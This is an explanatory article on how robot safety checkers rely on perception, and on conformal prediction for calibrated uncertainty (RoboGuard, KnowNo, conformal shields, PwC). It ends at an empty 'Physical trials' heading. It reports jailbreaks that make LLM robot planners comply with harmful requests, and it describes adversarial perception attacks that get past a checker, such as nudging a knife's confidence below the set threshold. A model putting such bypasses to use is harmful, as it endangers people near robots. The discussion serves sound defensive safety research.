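# Calibrated perception uncertainty in robot safety checking

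## How a robot's safety check depends on perception, and what calibration means

A robot's safety checker allows, changes or blocks the robot's planned actions according to safety rules. The rules may concern distance (stay a metre away from people), places (keep out of the loading bay) or things (do not hand a knife to a child). To apply them, the checker needs a description of the scene, which it gets from the perception system, the software that turns camera and depth data into object labels, positions or a map. Because perception systems make mistakes, research on calibrated perception uncertainty aims to provide an accurate measure of the possible error with each label or position, so that the planner or the checker can allow for it. Most of this work uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns any model's scores into sets of possible answers that contain the correct one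 at a chosen rate.

Classical robot safety often needed little of this because its rules were geometric. A collision check requires little more than an obstacle's position. Robots that take orders in ordinary language also need rules that depend on what objects are. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example that a soft toy must not go on a hot stove. Such a rule works only if the perception system correctly identifies both the toy and the stove.

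### One command, from camera to checker

In an invented example, someone tells a kitchen robot to bring the spatula from the counter to the child at the table, but the object on the counter is a knife. A camera takes a colour and depth image of the counter. An object detector, a neural network that draws boxes around things and names them, draws one box and labels it "spatula". Mapping software then records a spatula on the counter in the robot's map. A large language model (LLM) receives the command and the map as text and writes a plan: go to the counter, pick up the spatula, go to the table, hand it to the child. The safety checker compares each step with its rules, one of which forbids handing a knife to a child. The plan mentions no knife, so the checker approves it.

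Everything after the detector worked correctly, including the rule and the comparison, so a better proof of the checker's code would not have changed the result.

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, a safety checker tested on a wheeled robot with a depth camera and a laser scanner. Software on the robot builds a graph of places and objects, with links that record which places connect and which objects the robot can reach from each place. A GPT-4o planner writes plans from this graph. A second language model, which never receives the user's messages, uses the graph to turn three general rules (respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone, avoid hazardous areas) into specific constraints in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "never go to region 4". An algorithm then steps through the plan and tests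 it against the constraints. If the plan breaks one, the algorithm returns the safe specification instead.

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that this last stage always returns a plan that satisfies the constraints, whatever the planner proposed. In their trials, jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training) made the unguarded planner comply with harmful requests in 92.3% of simulated attempts and in every attempt on the physical robot. RoboGuard reduced these rates to 2.3% and zero.

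But the proof is relative to the constraints, and the constraints come from the map. In one physical trial, the planner was instructed to find a person and collide with them. The map held no person at first, so RoboGuard generated no constraint and let the robot explore. When the mapping software added a person, RoboGuard generated a constraint that stopped the collision. This approach is sensible as long as the person is added to the map. If the detector misses the person or labels them as a coat rack, the constraint never appears. Ravichandran and colleagues list the need for an accurate world model as their method's first limitation and leave the remedy to separate perception safeguards. Their simulated trials varied which places and objects were on the map, which does not test how the method handles false ones.

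The detector's uncertainty is usually lost early in this chain. In KnowNo, a planning method from *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023), the language model receives the robot's observation as text, which may come from an object detector. A list of object names doesn't show how close the second-best name for each object came, unless an engineer adds that information.

### What a confidence of 0.9 means

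Detectors do output more than a name. A typical classifier ends in a softmax, a function that converts the network's raw outputs into positive numbers that add up to one, and people read the largest as the model's confidence. It looks like a probability. Whether it behaves like one is an empirical matter, and calibration is the work of adjusting it, with labelled examples, until it matches how often the model is right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the usual definition: of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. In symbols,

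P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p for every p from 0 to 1,

where Ŷ is the predicted label, Y the true label and P̂ the stated confidence.

Ordinary training does not enforce calibration. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can still reduce its training loss by raising its confidence, so its confidence rises above its accuracy. Guo and colleagues found this over-confidence in deep networks of the time. They measured it with expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by the number of predictions in the bin. If a detector is right 70 times in 100 when it reports 0.9, the gap in that bin is 0.2.

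Some newer models err in the opposite direction. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, compared newer and older image classifiers and found the newer ones under-confident on familiar data. ConvNeXt, a newer design, was right on 86.2% of images from the ImageNet benchmark with an ECE of 0.094, while an older Vision Transformer was right on 81.8% with an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling, which divides the raw outputs by a single constant fitted on held-out data, reduced the ECE to 0.016 and 0.021 respectively. Under-confidence may be the safer error for a doctor reading a scan, but for a robot its effect depends on how the software uses the confidence score. If the software discards every detection below some cut-off, an under-confident detector can cause it to leave real knives off the map.

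That worry is real for open-vocabulary detectors, which search an image for whatever a text query describes and which language-driven robots tend to need. *Confidence Scores in Open-Vocabulary Detection Are a Biased Mixture* (Soon and Hsieh, 2026) tested three of them on everyday photographs. With the wording of the query fixed, one detector, GroundingDINO, gave small objects an average score of 0.180 and large ones 0.520. With the image and the box fixed, the average score fell from 0.403 to 0.194 when the query changed from the object's name to "an object". The scores were under-confident for objects of all sizes, especially small ones. A cut-off of 0.129 found half of the small objects, while a cut-off of 0.476 found half of the large ones, so no single cut-off suits both. In *Does Your VFM Speak Plant?* (2026), which studied plant detection, the same object could score 0.78 under one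 prompt and 0.15 under another.

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, are no better calibrated when asked how sure they are. In *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025), most of these models had an expected calibration error (ECE) above 0.25 in most settings and tended to be overconfident. The small models in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) had low calibration errors in most conditions, roughly 0.02 to 0.12, but an error of about 0.6 in the worst low-light condition.

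The same work shows that a good ECE can hide an uninformative confidence score. On clean images, one model stated almost the same confidence every time. Its calibration looked fine because it was nearly always right, but its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance (0.49 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The model's internal probabilities scored 0.92 on the same answers. A safety checker needs a confidence score that is lower when the label is wrong, and good average calibration does not ensure that.

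### Split conformal prediction

Temperature scaling is meant to correct the confidence number. Conformal prediction does not change that number, but uses labelled cases to work out how low a true label's confidence tends to go. The output is a prediction set, which contains all the answers that the calibrated system cannot rule out. The most common version is called split conformal prediction because it holds back some labelled data from training. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes it as follows for a classifier.

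1. Collect n labelled cases that the model did not see in training.
2. Give each case a nonconformity score, a number that is higher the worse an answer fits the model's output. The simplest choice is one minus the confidence that the model gave to the true label.
3. Sort the n scores from low to high. Choose an acceptable error rate α and take as the threshold the score at rank ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
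4. For a new image, compute the score of every possible label and put into the prediction set each label whose score does not exceed the threshold.

Suppose an engineer photographs 19 kitchen objects, labels them by hand and computes the 19 scores. With α = 0.1, the rank is ⌈20 × 0.9⌉ = 18, so the threshold is the 18th smallest score. If that score is 0.74, the set includes every label with a confidence of at least 0.26. The robot's camera then sees an object on the counter, and the classifier gives spatula 0.66, knife 0.30 and spoon 0.04. The scores are 0.34, 0.70 and 0.96, so the set is {spatula, knife}. A checker that uses this set applies the knife rule and blocks the handover. If it used only the top label, it would allow the handover.

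The choice of α can change what the robot does. At α = 0.2, the threshold would be the 16th smallest score. If that score were 0.65, the prediction set would no longer include "knife", and the robot would hand the object over.

What the engineer gets in return for the labelling is a guarantee on coverage, the share of cases in which the prediction set contains the truth:

1 − α ≤ P(the set contains the true label) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n+1).

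The lower bound holds however bad the model is, and the upper bound does too, as long as ties between scores are not a problem. The reason is a counting argument, which Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024) give in full in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, a survey for engineers of autonomous systems. If nothing distinguishes the new case from the 19 old ones, the score of its true label is equally likely to have any rank among all 20 scores. It is among the lowest 18 with probability 18/20, or 0.9, and whenever it is, the true label is in the set.

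This argument doesn't depend on any property of the network. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that even scores made of pure noise would give valid coverage. But the sets would then be large, random collections of labels, and a robot that relied on them would treat many harmless objects as possible knives. How useful the sets are depends entirely on the model's quality, and if its confidence ranks labels badly, the robot will be more cautious than it needs to be.

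### What the guarantee assumes

The condition that nothing distinguishes the new case from the others is called exchangeability. It means that the calibration cases and the new case could be shuffled without changing their joint distribution, and *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) calls it the key assumption behind the method's guarantee. Independent draws from one fixed distribution satisfy it. So the 19 photographs have to come from the same sort of kitchen, lighting, camera and mix of objects that the robot will work with.

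A change in weather alone can break the assumption that held-out data match the conditions a system will face. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) discusses two studies of car detectors whose designers tuned cut-offs once, on ordinary validation data, and then used them on shifted test data. In one study, the detector's errors on the new data were mostly missed objects. In the other, recalibration improved the confidence numbers, but fog still made the boxes less accurate. Neither method guarantees a miss rate in the new conditions. Ordinary recalibration also relies on this assumption, as *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) notes in its survey of detection across settings. It can even make calibration worse. When Hekler and colleagues severely corrupted images, temperature scaling increased the calibration error of EVA, a newer classifier, by 0.018 at the fourth of five severity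 levels and 0.034 at the fifth, compared with no correction.

A robot also breaks the assumption by moving. Where it chooses to go at one step affects what it sees at the next, so its images are not independent draws. This change in what a robot sees, caused by its own choice of movements, is called closed-loop shift. Ren and colleagues encountered it when they extended their planner from one step to several, and handled it by calibrating on whole sequences of steps.

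Even when exchangeability holds, coverage is an average over cases, so it doesn't guarantee that the prediction set for a particular object contains the truth. Angelopoulos and Bates illustrate this with two groups of people. The sets always contain the truth for the first group, which is 90% of the population, and never for the other 10%. Overall coverage is 90%, exactly on target. If knives were in the second group, a kitchen robot's coverage guarantee would still be valid, but it would give no protection against knives. The example is extreme, but rare and dangerous objects could plausibly have poor coverage, because detectors are usually trained on fewer examples of them.

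Without assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee 90% coverage for each individual object unless its prediction sets are so wide that they are uninformative. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) reviews the proofs. An engineer can instead calibrate separately for groups named in advance, such as knives, but each group then needs enough labelled data of its own. A target of 90% needs at least nine labelled knives, and a target of 99% needs at least 99. With fewer, the required rank is higher than the number of scores, so the threshold becomes infinite and every set includes every label.

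The average is also over possible batches of calibration data, and the true coverage varies from batch to batch. By the formula that Angelopoulos and Bates quote, about one batch of 19 photographs in ten would leave the robot with a true coverage below 81%. With 1,000 cases, coverage typically falls between 88% and 92%, which is why they recommend about that many. Ren and colleagues used 400 and tightened the threshold so that a randomly drawn batch would give at least the target coverage with 99% probability.

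Two further gaps matter more for robots than for most users of these sets. First, coverage over all sets does not carry over to sets of a given size, so sets with a single label, which let a robot proceed without extra care, may be wrong more than one time in ten. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest measuring coverage separately for each set size. Second, a set of labels exists only for an object the detector has found, so calibrating the labels does not help with a missed object, such as a knife. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) notes that detectors give no explicit uncertainty for the areas outside their boxes, so a missed object is treated as free space.

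### Responses to an ambiguous set, and the attacker

Given the set {spatula, knife}, a robot can plan pessimistically, which means acting as if the most dangerous member were the true one. If an action is safe for every member and the truth is a member, the action is safe. The drawback is that when the object really is a spatula, the robot refuses actions that would have been safe. Kim and colleagues argue that the size of this drawback depends on where in the system the uncertainty goes. If the part that controls motion receives the uncertainty as a set or a region in space, it can widen its margin only where the risk is, whereas reducing the uncertainty to one risk number tends to stop the robot altogether. In their example, a child walks towards a robot that is carrying a hot pan. A fixed rule would freeze the robot with the pan in its hand, but the robot could finish the task with a wider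 clearance (they suggest 1.0 m for heat against 0.3 m for ordinary collisions), a lower speed and a different place to put the pan down.

The robot can also look again, from closer or from another side, but that takes time and the second look is not fully independent of the first. In Soon and Hsieh's tests, scores rose with the size of the object in the image. Driving up to the counter therefore changes the scores, and a threshold set from photographs taken at two metres may not fit an image taken at half a metre.

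The robot can also ask a person. In KnowNo, the prediction set contains possible next actions instead of labels. If the set has one action, the robot carries it out, and if it has several, it asks someone to choose. The guarantee that Ren and colleagues prove then covers task completion, provided the person answers correctly, but the robot has to interrupt people to get those answers.

The errors discussed so far have been accidental. The attacker who matters for these methods causes errors deliberately, by changing what the sensors see and leaving the checker's code alone. They might put an object in the scene, stick a printed pattern on a knife's handle, change the lighting or send a false signal into a depth sensor. These are adversarial inputs, meaning images, objects or signals designed to make a model give a wrong output. The attacker may know the detector in detail, or may only be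 able to try patterns and watch the robot, but cannot change the rules, the calibration data or the threshold. RoboGuard's trials did not test this kind of attack. Their strongest attacker could read the checker's internal state and the map, and succeeded 5.2% of the time, but worked through prompts and could not make the map false. Kim and colleagues list manipulating perception, along with manipulating prompts, as a way past existing safeguards. In the kitchen example, the attacker only has to lower the detector's confidence in the knife from 0.30 to just under 0.26.

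## Proofs that link a calibrated prediction to a safe action

Pessimistic planning comes with a short proof. Let s be the true state of the scene and C the prediction set, and suppose that calibration gives P(s ∈ C) ≥ 1 − α. The planner takes an action only if it is safe for every member of C. If the action proves unsafe all the same, then s was not in C. Every unsafe outcome is therefore a case in which the set missed the truth, and

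P(unsafe action) ≤ P(s ∉ C) ≤ α.

With α = 0.1, a kitchen robot that treats {spatula, knife} as a knife makes an unsafe handover at most one time in ten, averaged over the objects it meets. The actual rate may be lower, since leaving the true object out of the set does harm only when that object is more dangerous than everything in the set. The proof requires coverage to hold in the situations where the robot acts, and at least one action to be safe for every object in the set. It holds however the planner chooses among the safe actions.

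The same argument works for distances. In an example from Lindemann and colleagues, a simulated robot must pass within 0.6 units of one location at step 5 and of another at step 15, but has only noisy sensor readings of both locations. The nonconformity score is the larger of the two sensor errors, so a single threshold c bounds both errors at once with 95% probability. The planner aims to pass within 0.6 − c of the sensed locations. The true distance is at most the sensed distance plus the sensor error, so it stays within 0.6 whenever the threshold holds. In 500 repetitions, the threshold held for 96.3% of cases with 100 calibration cases and for 95.7% with 1,000. If c had been above 0.6, no plan would have existed.

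This robot plans its whole path from one reading, so its movements cannot affect the data the guarantee relies on. Most robots take a new reading and replan at every step.

### The conformal shield

A shield is software that restricts the actions available to a robot as it runs. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) presents one for robots that estimate their own state imperfectly. Its example is an aircraft that uses a camera to follow the centreline of a taxiway.

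They model the aircraft as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a list of states, a list of actions and, for each state and action, the probability of each possible next state. The 15 states combine five positions relative to the centreline with three headings. The aircraft can go straight, turn left or turn right, and it fails if it leaves the taxiway or turns too far.

The construction starts by supposing that perception is perfect. For each state s and action a, a program computes σ(s, a), the probability of failure within the next n steps if the aircraft takes a now and the safest possible actions afterwards. The shield allows the actions whose risk is below a limit λ:

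Δ(s) = {a : σ(s, a) ≤ λ}.

Scarbro and colleagues prove that if the aircraft always takes an allowed action, whichever one it is, then

P(failure within n′ steps) ≤ 1 − (1 − λ)^n′.

At each step, an allowed action leads directly to failure with probability at most λ. Otherwise the aircraft reaches a state that has allowed actions of its own, and the same limit applies again. The probability of surviving n′ steps is therefore at least (1 − λ)^n′. This bound weakens quickly as n′ grows. With λ = 0.1, the strictest setting in the experiments, it allows a failure probability of up to 96% over 30 steps. Reducing that to 5% would require a λ of about 0.0017. In a small example from the paper, the failure probability equals the bound, so no sharper formula can hold for every system.

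The proof assumes that the aircraft starts in a state with an allowed action and never reaches a stuck state, meaning one that is not a failure but where the shield allows no action. Earlier shields avoided stuck states by comparing each action with the safest one available in the same state, so at least one action always passed. But even the safest action may be very likely to end in a crash, so those shields give no bound for a whole mission. A fixed limit gives a bound but may leave no allowed action. There is no general limit on how often this happens. Scarbro and colleagues show this with a system in which an allowed action leads almost certainly to a stuck state, though a longer lookahead n or a different λ would solve the problem in that system.

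To deal with imperfect perception, they use split conformal prediction to turn each camera image into a set of possible states, and allow only the actions that the shield allows for all of them:

Δ̂(C) = the intersection of Δ(s) over all s in C.

An aircraft at the far left of the taxiway and angled left can stay on it only by turning right, and one at the far right and angled right can do so only by turning left. If the set contains both states, no single action is sure to keep the aircraft on the taxiway.

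### The gap between calibration and use

Scarbro and colleagues want to guarantee that each action the shield allows has a true risk of at most λ, with probability at least 1 − α. This would follow from coverage if the calibration images came from the same distribution as the images the shielded aircraft sees. They do not, because the calibration data come at first from an unshielded aircraft that picks its actions at random, and a shielded aircraft visits different states. Scarbro and colleagues suggest running the shielded aircraft in simulation, collecting new images, recalibrating and repeating, but they leave to future work whether this would establish the guarantee. Even if it did, the guarantee would cover only one action and assume perfect perception from the next step on. They prove the bound for a whole mission only for perfect perception.

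The case for the full shield is therefore experimental. The team used a small wheeled robot in a simulator in place of the aircraft. They placed it at random on a taxiway, collected 5,500 images, and used 15% of them for calibration. They counted how often the perception network produced each set in each true state, and gave these frequencies to a model checker, a program that computes exact probabilities in an MDP. The results are computed probabilities over at most 30 steps, with no physical trials.

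The baseline applied the ordinary shield to the network's single best guess. Prediction sets generally reduced the probability of failure, and at 95% coverage they also made the aircraft more likely than the baseline to complete its run. At 99% and 99.5%, the sets were larger and the aircraft was very likely to get stuck, so it completed its run less often than the baseline. It also failed less often, partly because a stuck aircraft has stopped moving. A stricter λ had a similar effect.

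The result is probably optimistic, because the frequency table treats perception at each step as an independent draw that depends only on the true state. This model leaves out errors that persist across steps, such as glare that spoils ten images in a row.

Closed-loop shift also affects planners that move among people or other robots. A planner with wide safety margins takes different paths, the others react, and the prediction errors that set the margins change. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) calls this endogenous distribution shift. Its method calibrates on recorded movements, smooths the change in the prediction sets, runs the planner with the new sets, and repeats until the sets settle. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same effect among robots that coordinate their plans, and corrects for the change in the scores when the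 margins are updated.

Lindemann and colleagues describe another approach, robust conformal prediction, which assumes that the calibration and deployment distributions differ by at most a stated distance and raises the threshold to cover the worst case within it. If the distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event, coverage falls by at most roughly that distance. To keep 95% coverage when the distance may be 0.03, an engineer therefore calibrates for about 98%. The engineer has to know the distance, however, and a large one makes the threshold infinite. A related method assumes a limit on how far an attacker can change the input. Rahaman, Deshmukh and Hota (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, use a generative model to produce data for new environments and apply the robust version to the remaining mismatch between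 generated and real data. They tested their planner in simulation.

*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) avoids calibrating over the mix of states by estimating how often the perception system gives each output in each true state. These rates do not depend on how often the robot visits a state, so changing its route does not change them. Because engineers estimate the rates from limited data, the method uses ranges of probabilities. The rates can still change if something outside the state description, such as the lighting, affects the camera.

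### One step and a whole mission

Even perfect one-step coverage gives only a weak guarantee for a whole mission. Suppose a robot makes 100 decisions, each based on a prediction set that contains the truth with probability 0.95. If errors were independent, the robot would complete only about 0.6% of missions (0.95^100) without acting on a wrong set, though not every wrong set would cause harm.

Errors need not be independent from step to step. Coverage of 95% per step fixes the average number of errors at five per 100-step mission, but not how they are distributed across missions. If errors are concentrated in a few missions, for example because the camera is dirty for the whole trip, up to 95% of missions may be free of error while the rest have an error at every step. If errors are spread evenly, every mission may have some.

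The usual remedy is a union bound: the probability of at least one error is no greater than the sum of the error probabilities at each step. This holds without assuming independence. Dividing a total risk of 0.05 equally over 100 steps gives α = 0.05/100 = 0.0005 per step. Lindemann and colleagues show that a finite threshold requires at least (1 − α)/α calibration cases, which here is 0.9995/0.0005 = 1,999. With exactly that many, the threshold equals the largest score in the calibration data, so one mislabelled photograph could determine the size of every set the robot uses. At the same total risk, a mission of 1,000 steps would need 19,999 cases.

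One can also treat a whole run as one case and score it by its largest error at any step. The threshold then bounds the error at every step of a new run with probability 1 − α. At 95%, this takes at least 19 runs. Labelling them is hardly less work, since 19 runs of 100 steps contain 1,900 images, but the threshold no longer has to be such an extreme quantile of the scores. The multi-step version of KnowNo uses the same idea by calibrating on sequences. A single bound for the whole run still has to be wide enough for the step with the largest error.

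### Average, conditional and long-run guarantees

Ordinary coverage is an average over calibration batches, so a company that installs the same threshold on every robot may install one that is too low. In the example with 1,999 cases, about 37% of batches would leave the robots with a risk above 0.0005 per step.

A calibration-conditional guarantee, like the one in KnowNo, addresses this by ensuring that, with probability at least 1 − β over the draw of the calibration data, the threshold covers at least a share 1 − α of new cases. Lindemann and colleagues get this guarantee by computing the threshold for a coverage level that is higher by √(ln(1/β)/(2K)), where K is the number of calibration cases. For 95% coverage with 99% confidence, this threshold is finite only from about 960 cases. An exact calculation requires fewer cases. If the threshold is the largest of K scores, it covers less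 than 95% of new cases only when all K scores fall in the lowest 95% of the distribution, which has probability 0.95^K. This drops below 1% at K = 90. For the per-step risk of 0.0005, the same calculation gives about 9,200 cases instead of 1,999.

Both guarantees assume that new cases resemble the calibration cases. Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès (2021) introduced in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, drops this assumption and corrects the sets as the robot works. After each step the robot learns whether the last set contained the truth and adjusts its working error rate:

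α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − e_t),

where e_t is 1 if the set missed and 0 if it did not, and γ is a step size. A miss lowers the working rate and widens the next set, and a hit narrows it slightly. Adding up the updates over T steps shows that the share of misses equals α + (α_1 − α_{T+1})/(γT). The working rate cannot fall far below zero, because at zero the set contains every possible answer and cannot miss. The last term therefore cannot push the share of misses much above α when T is large.

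*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this a weaker guarantee, since coverage holds only on average over the stream of data. The update rule determines how much weaker. With α = 0.1, γ = 0.05 and a starting working rate of 0.1, each hit adds 0.005 to the working rate and each miss subtracts 0.045. After 60 hits in a row, perhaps along an empty corridor, the working rate is 0.4 and the sets are narrow. If the robot then turns into a crowded hall, its sets can miss nine times in a row before they widen to include everything. At ten decisions a second, that is nearly a second of wrong sets at the busiest point of the trip. The guarantee permits this, even though nine misses in 69 steps is a miss rate of 13%.

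Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, apply the same kind of update to a robot's decisions, without prediction sets. A single number λ_t controls how cautious the planner is, and the robot adjusts it after each step according to the loss it just incurred. Their bound on average loss holds for any sequence of events, even one that an opponent chooses. It requires a condition they call eventual safety, which means that some cautious setting must keep the average loss low within K steps of the robot adopting it. This allows for a robot that cannot stop instantly. The method lets the planner ignore uncertainty that does not affect its path, such as a badly predicted pedestrian on the far side of a square.

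The bound still concerns an average. In the navigation example, the aim is an average distance of at least two metres from the nearest person. A robot that spent half its time four metres away and the other half touching someone would meet that target. The update also depends on learning the true outcome afterwards. A robot soon observes where a pedestrian went, but it may never learn that the object it identified as a spatula was a knife. Delayed labels also cause difficulty.

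### Bounds that depend on the robot's state

These methods are cautious largely because they use one bound everywhere. Perception errors often depend on where the robot is: images blur at speed, and laser scans become ambiguous near corners. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, divide the state space into regions and calibrate each one separately. The score for a region is the largest perception error that occurs while a run is in that region. Region i gets a share α_i of the total risk α, so the probability that the error there exceeds its bound during a run is at most α_i. By a union bound, the probability that this happens in any region is at most α. The union bound has one term per region, while a bound for every time step would need 90 terms in the first of their two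 examples. With α = 0.05 split equally over seven regions, each region still needs at least 139 runs.

They then use the bounds in reachability analysis, which computes an area containing every state the system could occupy at each step, given the limits on its errors. If this area never includes an unsafe state, the system is safe for the whole run with probability at least 1 − α. The robot's controller is fixed and does not use the bounds, so adopting them does not change where the robot goes. The calibration runs therefore remain representative, which avoids the closed-loop problem of the conformal shield. The drawback is that the analysis happens before deployment. A checker that looked up the bound for the robot's current region during a run would have to rely on the estimated position, which is itself uncertain.

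In simulation, the gain from region-based bounds depended on how strongly the error varied with position. The errors differed greatly between positions in the first test, Mountain Car, a standard control problem in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, here using blurred camera images. With seven regions, the total size of the reachable area was 4.360, against 5.508 for the best method that varied the bound by time step. The bounds held in 95.2% of test runs. Verification took 256 hours, compared with 48 for the time-based method, and with only two or three regions the region-based method did worse. In the other test, a model racing car with a laser scanner, the best results were nearly equal at 2.456 and 2.469 square metres. The region-based bounds certified a slightly larger distance from the wall, about 21 cm against 20 cm.

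### Hazards outside the proofs

All these proofs take the safety rules and the model of the robot as given. If the rules forbid handing a child a knife but do not mention scissors, a robot whose prediction sets are always right can still hand over the scissors. The proofs also do not cover hazards that the model leaves out. In the taxiing example, the 15 states describe only the aircraft's position and heading, so the shield would approve driving into a fuel truck parked on the centreline. Scarbro and colleagues state the assumption that engineers can model the part of the system that matters for safety. That part includes the movement probabilities. Their model gives each command a 90% chance of working as intended, and if strong wind or a worn actuator lowers that chance, the shield underestimates the risk.

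Objects that the detector misses are harder to handle because they have no prediction set and contribute no score during calibration. An engineer can correct the statistics by giving each missed object an infinite score, which counts it as an error. If the detector misses 3% of knives, a 95% target for knives leaves only 2% for wrong labels, and no finite threshold can meet a 98% target.

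## Trials with calibrated obstacle positions

Calibration accounts for missed objects if the score is based on the whole area that the detector reports as occupied. Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2025) used this idea in *Perceive With Confidence* to guide a four-legged robot across furnished rooms. Mei, Dixit and colleagues (2025) then published a longer version under the same title, adding a second perception model and faster physical trials. They call the method PwC.

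### A margin that holds from every viewpoint

PwC starts from 3DETR, a pretrained detector that draws three-dimensional boxes around the objects in depth-camera data. It takes the 15 likeliest boxes, moves every side outwards by the same margin and treats everything inside them as occupied. Calibration sets the margin:

1. Build calibration rooms in which the engineers know exactly where every obstacle is.
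2. In each room, run the detector from every viewpoint on a fixed list. For each viewpoint, find the smallest margin at which the enlarged boxes contain every visible part of the obstacles.
3. Take the largest of these margins as the room's nonconformity score.
4. Apply split conformal prediction to the room scores. The resulting threshold is the margin for all new rooms.

Suppose a margin of 0.1 m is enough from most places in a room, but a spot near the door requires 0.6 m because the detector misjudges the depth of one chair from there. The room's score is then 0.6 m. If the detector misses a chair entirely from some viewpoint, the boxes around other objects have to grow until they cover it, which makes the score large.

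Mei and colleagues allowed an error in 15% of new rooms and used 400 simulated calibration rooms. Like Ren and colleagues, they tightened the threshold so that the error rate would stay within 15% for 99% of possible calibration batches. Their formula sets the threshold at roughly the 357th smallest score, compared with the 341st for plain 85% coverage. The resulting margin was 0.75 m.

The worst-case score protects PwC from closed-loop shift, the problem that left Scarbro and colleagues without a proof for their shield. Because the margin covers the worst viewpoint in the room, the planner's choice of route doesn't affect coverage, and an engineer can replace the planner without recalibrating. If the planner never leaves the area known to be free, then by the argument from coverage to safety, collisions occur in at most 15% of rooms.

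This guarantee is a rate across rooms, so a robot that stays in one home could meet the same error every day. In up to 15% of homes, the map may be wrong from at least one viewpoint. The guarantee also covers only the viewpoints on the list, since no program can test every possible position. A real robot will mostly stand between the sampled positions, where the proof relies on errors changing little over short distances. The main text of the longer paper gives 400 sampled configurations, while its appendix gives 2,000 with the same margin and success rate.

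### Shrinking the occupied area

A margin of 0.75 m on every side turns a chair half a metre wide into a block two metres wide. A few such blocks would fill most of a room and leave the robot nowhere to go. PwC shrinks the blocks by combining views. Each view gives an estimate of the occupied area, and a filter keeps only the area common to all the estimates. If the robot sees one side of the chair clearly from the left and another from the right, each view removes some floor from the block, which shrinks towards the chair.

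The filter is sound only because the margin holds from all viewpoints at once, so one clear view is enough to mark a patch of floor as free for the rest of the run. If the margin were instead right in 95% of views taken separately, the filter would accumulate the errors from the other 5%, and the free area would become less reliable as the robot looked around.

The planner treats areas the robot has not yet seen as unknown and keeps the robot out of them. If the goal is not yet inside the free area, the robot heads for a point on the edge of that area and looks again. The planner also rejects any state from which the robot could no longer avoid a collision, such as moving too fast to stop before a wall.

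### Results in simulated rooms

The simulated tests took place in 100 new rooms, each 8 m by 8 m, with one to five chairs from a library of furniture models. The robot had 140 seconds to get within 1 m of a goal about 7 m away. Mei and colleagues counted a collision if the robot touched an obstacle, and a misdetection if the area that the planner considered free ever overlapped a real obstacle.

With PwC, the robot reached the goal in 90% of rooms, with misdetections in 7% and no collisions. One comparison method, which was not calibrated, enlarged each box more when the detector was less confident in it. With that method, the robot reached the goal in 97% of rooms, with misdetections in 67% and collisions in 3%. Whether avoiding those collisions is worth reaching the goal less often depends on what the robot might hit.

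The uncalibrated method was also well within the 15% limit on collisions, because the robot's route happened not to cross most of the errors in its map. Collision counts in sparsely furnished rooms are therefore a weak test. Another comparison method, CP-avg, used conformal prediction but averaged errors over viewpoints instead of taking the worst, which gave a margin of only 0.05 m. Its collision rate at the 15% setting was 14% in one set of simulations and 1% in another. Misdetection rates distinguished the methods much better. At every setting, PwC kept misdetections below the allowed rate and CP-avg exceeded it. In a harder test, with one chair directly between the robot and its goal, PwC met the collision limit, while CP-avg and the raw detector both exceeded it.

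Mei and colleagues also tested closed-loop shift directly by making the planner weigh the remaining distance to the goal ten times more heavily, which changed the mix of positions the robot visited. The share of runs with a misdetection rose from 54% to 64% with CP-avg and from 0% to 2% with PwC. Collisions with CP-avg fell from 14% to 2%, which suggests that the new routes happened to avoid more of the map's errors.

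### What the margin costs, and ways to reduce it

Several other experiments in the longer paper concern how much the margin hinders the robot. Training the detector further on rooms of the same kind reduces its errors but leaves fewer rooms for calibration. With 200 rooms for each purpose, the margin fell to 0.64 m and the robot reached its goal in 94% of runs. With 300 rooms for training and only 100 for calibration, the margin rose to 0.93 m and the success rate fell to 76%. A smaller calibration set requires a larger allowance for the chance that its rooms are unrepresentative.

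Checking fewer viewpoints gives a smaller margin, but it can also make the robot less likely to reach its goal, because the planner builds its routes from the same list. With 1,050 sampled configurations instead of 2,000, the margin was 0.71 m and the robot reached its goal in only 47% of runs, probably because the planner had too few points to build a path.

Boxes also describe many objects poorly. The first tests used chairs lined up with the walls. When the chairs stood at random angles, the margin grew to 1.10 m, because a box aligned with the room has to be large to contain a chair that stands diagonally. Mei and colleagues therefore applied the same calibration to NU-MCC, a model that estimates how far each point in space is from the nearest surface. They marked as occupied every point whose estimated distance was below a threshold, and raised the threshold in each of 300 calibration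 rooms until the marked points covered the real furniture from all 812 sampled configurations. In 100 rooms with rotated chairs, the robot still had no collisions and reached its goal much more often than with boxes. The paper reports the gain as 46% in one place and 40% in another. Both versions have the same guarantee, so the gain comes from describing the furniture better.

### Physical trials

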